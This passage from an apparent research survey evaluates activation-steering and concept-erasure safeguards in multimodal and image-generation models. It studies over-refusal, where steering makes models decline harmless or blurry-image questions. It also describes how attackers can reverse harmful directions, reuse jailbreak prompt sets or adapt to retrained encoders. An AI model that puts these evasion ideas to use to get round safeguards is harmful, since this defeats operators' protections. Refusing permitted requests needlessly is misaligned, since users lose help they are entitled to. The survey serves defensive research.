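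where the two values of s are the concept's similarities to the picture and to its caption, and a smaller result is better. A pair with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1.55, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1.18 and ranks higher, although both average 0.5. The formula therefore favours examples in which the picture and the caption both show the concept.

Each concept's direction is the difference between the mean of its best examples and the mean of an equal number of poor ones. A stronger multimodal model rates the concepts as desirable or undesirable. The directions then initialize a sparse autoencoder, whose features adapt to the model's activations during training.

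If a hidden state contains 0.8 of a "violence" feature and 0.5 of a "kitchen" feature, DACO subtracts 0.8 times the violence direction and leaves the kitchen feature unchanged. It also adds a fixed amount of every feature with a desirable label, whatever the input, with no condition like the one in MARS. Larger amounts improved safety but lowered MMMU accuracy.

The labels are much coarser than the dictionary. To save computation, Luo and colleagues use a single average of the most undesirable concepts and label every feature close enough to it "undesirable". But if different harms share few directions, as Park and colleagues found in text encoders, features for some harms will be too far from the average to get the label.

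The table compares DACO with simply adding desirable concept vectors and subtracting undesirable ones. The first number in each cell is the MM-SafetyBench safety score, out of 100, and the second is accuracy on MMMU.

| Model | No steering | Added vectors | DACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.2 / 54.6% | 73.5 / 44.1% | 98.4 / 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 66.9 / 34.6% | 98.8 / 29.2% | 99.5 / 33.1% |
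| InternVL3.5 | 71.9 / 66.3% | 92.9 / 53.2% | 98.7 / 62.0% |

DACO made every model safer than added vectors did, with a smaller loss of accuracy. On JailBreakV, a harder safety test, DACO raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 54.3 to 84.1. On MOSSBench, which consists of harmless requests with alarming details, the model refused 11% of the time with DACO, compared with 9% without steering, 18% with added vectors and 22% with a written safety instruction. Generating each token took about 15% longer with DACO.

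The starting dictionary accounts for only a small part of the result. An autoencoder of the same type with random starting values scored 82.2 on JailBreakV and 50.5% on MMMU, compared with 84.1 and 52.1% for the full method. The MMMU figures don't show whether DACO reduces accuracy more than MARS does, because unsteered InternVL3.5 scored 66.3% in one paper and 51.3% in the other.

### Refusal on any chosen topic

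An operator may want a chatbot to decline harmless requests that fall outside its purpose. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CR-VLM, which lets the operator define the forbidden topics with examples. To find a refusal direction, CR-VLM appends a refusal such as "Sorry," to each forbidden request and subtracts the model's average state without this ending from its average state with it. Comparing states with and without a written instruction to refuse gives a poorer direction, because such an instruction often has little effect on models with weak safety training.

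This gives a strong push towards refusal, but contains no information about which requests to refuse. A small additional network learns that from 200 allowed and 200 forbidden examples. For forbidden requests, training rewards it for predicting the steered state, and for allowed ones it rewards leaving the state alone. If $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ are the average changes to forbidden and allowed requests, another term penalises

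$$\cos^2(\Delta_{\text{out}},\Delta_{\text{in}})$$

This term stops the network from pushing both kinds of request in the same direction. When biology was the allowed subject, LLaVA-1.5 refused 97.0% of biology questions without the term. With it, the model refused almost none of them but still refused 95.0% of questions on other subjects. Another term encourages the network to use the picture as well as the words.

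Human raters judged that, across four models and six choices of allowed subject, CR-VLM refused 79.5–99.5% of forbidden questions and at most 10.5% of allowed ones. The questions were all on school and university subjects, which are easier to tell apart than a surgical photograph and a picture of an assault. The experiment shows that one refusal vector can work for many policies, but deciding when to apply it is the hard part of a safety policy.

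### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give evidence that these two parts are also separate in text-only chatbots. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message, before the model replies. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the message with those at the last formatting token.

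The model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so the informative cases are the harmful requests it accepts and the harmless ones it refuses. At the end of the message, the model's representations of these requests grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the whole input they grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. The model had often judged correctly whether a request was harmful and then responded wrongly.

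Each position gives its own direction, and adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was meant to answer with "Certainly" or "No". It normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

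The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because a vector that only encouraged refusal would not produce an affirmative answer. The unchanged "No" doesn't prove that the model's judgement stayed the same, because a push towards refusal may itself favour the word "No".

A direction computed in the usual way, as the difference in means between refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, can mix harmfulness with refusal. In a two-dimensional example with harmfulness as the first coordinate and refusal as the second, refused harmful requests lie at (1, 1) and accepted harmless ones at (0, 0). The direction, scaled to length 1, is then (0.71, 0.71). An accepted harmful request at (1, 0) and a refused harmless one at (0, 1) both score 0.71 along it. A safeguard that relies on this score would treat them alike, although the first needs steering towards refusal and the second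 away from it.

MARS is vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same direction to choose which inputs to steer and to steer them. It also reads that direction at the end of the whole input, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a signal of whether the model will refuse. If the same holds for pictures, MARS strengthens refusals that the model was already likely to make and misses harmful inputs that it is about to accept. This may be one reason Gemma 3 still described more than half of the unsafe pictures.

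An alternative is to detect harmfulness at the end of the user's message and then add the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard already does the detection step for text, classifying a request by whether its state lies nearer to the harmful or the harmless group. On requests that used persuasion to get round Qwen2's refusals, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. The signal also persisted after the model was trained to accept harmful requests. But if a picture keeps the model from recognising the harm at all, as Zou and colleagues' probes suggest for LLaVA-1.5, there is no signal for this design to detect.

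Steering along the harmfulness direction has two drawbacks. It changes the model's judgement, so a wrongly steered chatbot may tell a user that an innocent picture is dangerous. It also relies on safety training having linked that judgement to refusal, and this link may be weak in the models that most need protection. *HARC* (2026) tries to strengthen the link by fine-tuning the model to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

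*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A single vector is therefore better suited to producing refusals than to detecting all the inputs that should be refused.

### Refusals that have other causes

Models also decline to answer when they can't tell what a picture shows, or when an instruction has made them cautious. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL declined to answer 32% of questions from VQA-v2, a set about everyday photographs, although it had answered all of them without it.

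Gupta and Chakraborty tested whether the model still used the image when it abstained. They corrupted each image and measured how much the score of the model's first word changed. The image still influenced that word, which they interpret as a sign that the model could get the answer from the image but did not output it. They then computed a direction from answered to abstained questions and subtracted it from the hidden states.

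| Test for Qwen3-VL | Abstained | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 32% → 9% | 63% → 81% | 5% → 10% |
| GQA, on relations between objects | 28% → 5% | 53% → 63% | 19% → 32% |
| POPE, on whether an object is present | 56% → 1% | 41% → 68% | 3% → 33% |

The direction clearly affects whether the model answers, but only the VQA-v2 results strongly support the claim that the model had been withholding correct answers. If its earlier answers on POPE stayed the same, about half of its new ones were wrong, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. Much of the model's caution on POPE was therefore justified by its uncertainty.

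Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, computed a refusal direction from harmless questions that could not be answered from the picture. They subtracted a model's average internal state on the questions it attempted from its average on those it declined. Adding this direction raised the refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. They also tested a random direction and one computed from shuffled labels in two conditions, and neither clearly increased refusals.

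A language model sorted the replies by their stated reason. Between 43% and 82% of the new refusals cited a lack of visual evidence, and most of the rest had no clear reason. For at most 1.1% of questions, steering turned an attempted answer into a refusal on safety grounds. The steered models still answered all 704 requests to describe a picture, and their accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point.

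A model can therefore refuse more often without detecting more harm. Suresh and colleagues did not compare their direction with one computed from harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of refusal share a final step. If they do, a safety method that strengthens this step could also make a model refuse harmless questions about blurred or ambiguous pictures.

Counting refusals by stock phrases would hide such a side effect. D'Incà and colleagues looked for phrases such as "I am unable to", which could begin either a refusal to explain how to hurt someone or a truthful reply that a street sign is too blurred to read. Phrase counts can also miss failures. When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned models to decline unanswerable questions, up to 33% of replies contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer.

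## How the defences hold up against evasion and stricter measurement

Anyone who has the same encoder as a defender can compute the same harmful direction, then add it to make a vector more violent instead of subtracting it to make the vector less violent. In *ASCG*, Kil, Park and colleagues (2026) present a safeguard that finds and corrects only the harmful parts of an unfinished picture, and they warn that someone could use the same technique to amplify harm. Researchers have already recovered erased concepts and bypassed filters, so the strength of a defence depends partly on what an attacker can access.

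### What each side needs

To compute a direction, an attacker or defender needs the encoder's weights and some labelled examples. The examples are rarely an obstacle. SafeDiffusion-R1, for example, computed its direction from eight phrases. An attacker without the weights has to query the system many times and learn from its answers.

| System | Weights | Queries | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
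| Hosted, with a private encoder | Only the operator has them | The attacker needs many, and the operator can limit and record them | Both sides need some, and the operator can also learn from users' real inputs |
| Hosted, with a public encoder | Both sides have the encoder's, but only the operator has the rest | The attacker can do much of the work offline and needs fewer | Both sides need only a few |
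| Downloadable | Both sides have all of them | The attacker can run any number unobserved | Both sides need only a few, and the attacker needs none to remove a separate filter |

The operator of a hosted system can retrain a public encoder and keep the new weights secret. But methods such as Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP keep harmless vectors near their old positions so that existing systems still work. The public encoder therefore probably remains a useful guide to the private one for attackers.

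The operator of a hosted system can at least respond after an attack, but the developer of a downloadable model can't withdraw the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where the attacker knows the task and the right answers, while the defender must train the encoder without knowing which task it will face. Safety systems have a similar imbalance. Even with the same information, the defender has the harder job, because an attacker needs only one input that works, while the defender has to cover every kind of harm without blocking harmless requests.

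### Stored prompts and attackers who adapt

Most tests of these defences reuse prompts that other researchers wrote to get past older systems. Poppi and colleagues tested ShieldCLIP on one such set, Ring-A-Bell, and report that it reduced Stable Diffusion v1.4's rate of harmful images from 62.5% to 0.0%. On two others, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, about 40% of images were harmful without a defence and just over 1% with ShieldCLIP. DES did about as well on all three.

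The 0.0% comes from a small test. All the Ring-A-Bell rates in the paper are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 images or prompts. If none of 80 independent images is harmful, the true rate for such prompts could still be nearly 4%.

A bigger test of the same kind would still say little about an attacker who adapts. An evasive prompt works because a particular system responds to its words in a harmful way. Retraining the encoder moves the vectors, so the old prompt may stop working even if other words now have the same effect. Write h(p) for the probability that the new system draws something harmful in response to prompt p. A stored test and an adaptive one measure different quantities:

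$$\text{stored}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{old}}}h(p),\qquad \text{adaptive}=\max_{p\in P}h(p)$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}$ is the list of n old prompts, and P is the set of all prompts the attacker could try, including that list. The adaptive figure is never lower than the stored one and can be far higher. If a system blocks all 80 old prompts but reliably generates violent images from an untested phrase, the stored figure is 0% and the adaptive one is close to 100%.

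Zhang and colleagues found a related effect with images. They made tiny changes to photographs of six kinds of animal, which reduced every photograph's CLIP similarity to a caption of the form "A photo of a ...". But when they compared the same altered photographs with richer descriptions of each animal, only 64.8% had become less similar. With a measure that also compared parts of each photograph with the descriptions, the figure was 28.6%. The encoder was the same throughout. An attack can therefore fail simply because the similarity measure has changed, which is little evidence of how hard it would be to create a new attack against the new measure.

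Results on stored prompts can also depend on small details of training. Yousaf and colleagues tested seven values for the number of neighbours that SAGE is meant to preserve. The attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell was 15.9% with 5 neighbours, 2.8% with 15, 11.2% with 25, 2.8% with 50 and 14.0% with 75. They chose 15, which had the lowest average rate over the attack sets. But they used prompts from the same sets for the final evaluation, so SAGE's published average of 1.2% is probably somewhat too low.

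Tests with the same name can differ a good deal. The rate of harmful images on Ring-A-Bell with Safe-CLIP was 21.3% in Poppi and colleagues' test and 65.4% in Yousaf and colleagues'. Without it, the rates were 62.5% and 98.1%, so Safe-CLIP removed about two thirds of the harmful images in the first test and one third in the second.

Yousaf and colleagues also report a test that they call adaptive and white-box (the attacker knows the model's weights). Attacks succeeded 84.5–95.5% of the time against the unprotected model, 2.6–6.8% against AdvUnlearn and 1.3–2.3% against SAGE, depending on which classifier judged the images. However, these rates come from a set of 310 prompts, and the researchers don't say whether anyone fitted those prompts to SAGE's retrained encoder. If the prompts target the original encoder, this is another test with stored prompts, though stronger ones.

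Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, varied the generation process instead of the prompt. Their safeguard, EBSG, divides each harm into families, such as "naked body" within sexual content. It steers the affected parts of a picture away from the relevant family and towards a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person".

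One test of EBSG generated 24 pictures with random disturbances for each of 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, then selected the picture for each prompt that NudeNet rated most likely to be unsafe. Only one of the 79 selected pictures showed full nudity, and two other ways of selecting pictures gave the same count. Taking the worst of 24 attempts is closer to what a persistent attacker would do than judging a single attempt. But the disturbances were random and did not target EBSG's weaknesses, and the prompts were old.

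### Training the encoder against attacks

Adversarial training creates attacks while the encoder is learning and trains it to resist them. For an image encoder g with weights θ, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\bigl(g_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The inner step searches for the small change δ to image x that most increases the error on its correct label y. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Zhang and colleagues set ε, the limit on δ, to 1/255, so each colour value could change by at most one of 255 steps, too little for people to see.

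SAFT's attack reduces an image's average similarity to five descriptions of the object written by a language model, whereas earlier methods push the image away from a single caption. The attacks should therefore depend less on the wording of one caption. Language models sometimes make things up, so SAFT keeps only the five descriptions closest to the object's name in CLIP's text space. Without this filter, average accuracy under attack fell by 1.7 percentage points.

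The table gives average accuracy on 15 datasets that were not part of the training. FARE and TGA-ZSR are earlier adversarial training methods.

| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fine-tuned on unaltered images | 52.7% | 6.6% |
| FARE | 58.7% | 17.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% |
| SAFT | 55.3% | 35.4% |

This test is more convincing than one with stored prompts because the attacker has full access to the encoder. Against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, SAFT's accuracy was 30.1%, only 1.2 points above TGA-ZSR's. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but earlier methods already provided much of the benefit.

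Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary objects and scenes, not harmful content. Results varied widely between tasks. SAFT kept 85% of its normal accuracy under attack on STL-10, which has ten broad categories such as animals and vehicles, but only 34% on a set of aircraft models. If fine distinctions are generally more fragile, a filter for hateful symbols might gain less from SAFT than one for nudity. A developer would also have to recompute any directions for harmful concepts after SAFT training, because it changes the image vectors.

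Adversarial training can make a text encoder worse at handling harmless prompts, as AdvUnlearn shows. In Yousaf and colleagues' comparison, AdvUnlearn had the lowest average attack success rate over five stored prompt sets, at 0.4%. But its TIFA score, which measures how well pictures match the details of harmless prompts, was 17.3% below the original model's. When asked for two objects, the generator drew both correctly 20.5% of the time with AdvUnlearn, compared with 34.9% for the original model and 34.4% for SAGE. SAGE had an average attack success rate of 1.2% without adversarial training, so AdvUnlearn's extra protection on these prompts was small relative to the loss in how well its pictures matched harmless prompts. Adversarial training might have a larger advantage against attackers who adapt to each encoder, but the 310-prompt test doesn't establish whether it does.

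### When the same classifiers supply the labels and the scores

Poppi and colleagues used NudeNet and Q16 both to label ViSUv2's training pictures and to calculate ShieldCLIP's main harmful rates, so those rates can hide the classifiers' errors. Suppose the two classifiers recognise 80 of 100 harmful pictures. Training then redirects those 80 and preserves the other 20 as safe. If the retrained system produces pictures like those 20, the same classifiers will miss them again, and the measured harmful rate will be 0%.

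Q16 makes the scoring more circular because it takes CLIP's image vectors as input. If CLIP represents some kind of harm poorly, Q16 will detect it poorly, and ShieldCLIP, which starts from CLIP, may also redirect it poorly. Training used only the classifiers' yes-or-no labels, not their scores or gradients, so ShieldCLIP could learn little about their finer quirks, but it could still learn from their wrong labels.

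To check for this problem, Poppi and colleagues scored the same images with LlavaGuard, a multimodal language model that judges images against a written policy and was not used in the labelling or training. The first number in each cell below is the harmful rate according to NudeNet and Q16, and the second is the rate according to LlavaGuard.

| Prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4 | No defence | DES | ShieldCLIP |
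|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 38.1% / 24.8% | 3.9% / 2.1% | 3.5% / 1.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 40.0% / 70.7% | 1.2% / 3.3% | 1.1% / 0.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 41.7% / 64.2% | 1.3% / 0.0% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 62.5% / 67.5% | 0.0% / 7.5% | 0.0% / 1.3% |

ShieldCLIP's rates stayed low, so its success doesn't depend entirely on the classifiers that labelled its training data. On Ring-A-Bell, LlavaGuard gave different rates for ShieldCLIP and DES, although the other classifiers had detected no harm in either.

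The classifiers disagree far more about the unprotected model. For I2P's hate prompts, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 40.5% of its pictures, while LlavaGuard flagged 16.1%. For sexual prompts, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 24.1% and LlavaGuard flagged 44.7%. The evidence that ShieldCLIP greatly reduces harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of harmful pictures.

The human judges who preferred ShieldCLIP's images made 1,200 comparisons, 400 with each of three rivals, but none with DES, the closest competitor. They only judged which of two images was safer, or called a tie, so their answers don't show how many of ShieldCLIP's images were harmful.

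### Unrecognisable pictures that count as safe

A defence can also lower its rate of harmful pictures by ruining the pictures in general. With Poppi and colleagues' cosine-only version of ShieldCLIP, the generator's pictures of everyday scenes barely matched their captions, with a CLIP similarity of 0.096 instead of 0.266. Only 2.8% of its pictures from ViSUv2's unsafe prompts counted as harmful, so it scored better on safety than both Safe-CLIP (6.1%) and the unprotected model (25.4%).

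The problem showed up in the quality scores here because the damage extended to everyday captions. In their paper on EBSG, Kil and colleagues point out that a system may draw everyday scenes well and produce noise only for sensitive prompts. Researchers usually measure quality on everyday prompts and safety on sensitive ones, so neither test would catch this. NudeNet checks for exposed body parts, so it labels noise as safe.

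Kil and colleagues therefore propose checking harm and relevance on the same sensitive prompts. A multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, sorts each picture into one of four classes. For nudity, "safe" means a fully covered person, "partial" includes swimwear and lingerie, "full" means explicit nudity, and "not relevant" means no person is shown. Only the safe and partial classes count as successes.

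The table compares this check with NudeNet on the same pictures generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts. RECE edits the generator's weights, and SGF is an add-on to SAFREE.

| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Full | Not relevant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 45.6% |
| RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| SAFREE | 8.9% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 83.5% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 1.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 84.8% |
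| EBSG | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 96.2% |

RECE and SAFREE score as equally safe on NudeNet, but nearly half of RECE's pictures contained no person. Q16 scores can be misleading in the same way. On I2P's self-harm prompts, Q16 flagged 13.3% of pictures from the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the lowest rate of any method. The four-class check counted only 5.0% of those pictures as successes, and the rest were full violations or not relevant.

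The "Not relevant" label covers clear pictures as well as unrecognisable ones, so an empty beach would get the same label as noise. Kil and colleagues looked at the pictures with this label from their test with random disturbances and found that all were clear but had drifted from the requested scene. The 45.6% for RECE is therefore not a count of ruined pictures. The check also doesn't compare pictures with their prompts, so any fully clothed person counts as a success, whatever scene the user asked for.

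The ranking also depends on whether partial nudity counts as a success. In the *ASCG* paper, which uses the same four classes, counting it gives ASCG a success rate of 83.5% on Ring-A-Bell prompts, SAFREE 77.2% and RECE 54.4%. If only fully safe pictures counted, SAFREE would come first with 58.2%, followed by RECE with 51.9% and ASCG with 39.2%. On these figures, an operator who allows swimwear would choose ASCG, and one who forbids any exposure would choose SAFREE.

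The two papers also report different results for the unprotected model. *ASCG* reports full nudity in 74.7% of its Ring-A-Bell pictures, compared with 50.6% in the table above, although most of the figures for other methods are identical. The reason is unclear, but the difference changes how much each defence appears to reduce nudity.

The language model also makes mistakes. Kil and colleagues compared its labels with the majority view of human judges on 328 pictures covering eight kinds of harm. With the safe and partial classes merged, the labels matched the majority view on 82.6% of pictures, ranging from 70.0% for harassment to 93.0% for sexual content. The judges agreed with all 79 of the model's "not relevant" labels, but with only 32 of its 85 "full violation" labels. The model therefore detects irrelevant pictures reliably but exaggerates severe harm. The comparison used pictures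 from the unprotected model, SAFREE and EBSG, so it doesn't confirm the labels for RECE.

EBSG's lead also depends partly on tuning. Its average success rate on I2P was 73.6% with separate settings for each of the seven harms and 66.0% with the same settings for all of them. The best rival, TRCE, reached 64.8%. If Kil and colleagues chose the separate settings by their scores on the test prompts, their results are also partly circular.

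Poppi and colleagues did not apply a four-class check to ShieldCLIP. Widespread noise is unlikely, because their human judges usually preferred ShieldCLIP for keeping the harmless content of unsafe prompts. But preferences between two systems don't measure how often ShieldCLIP loses the scene the user asked for.
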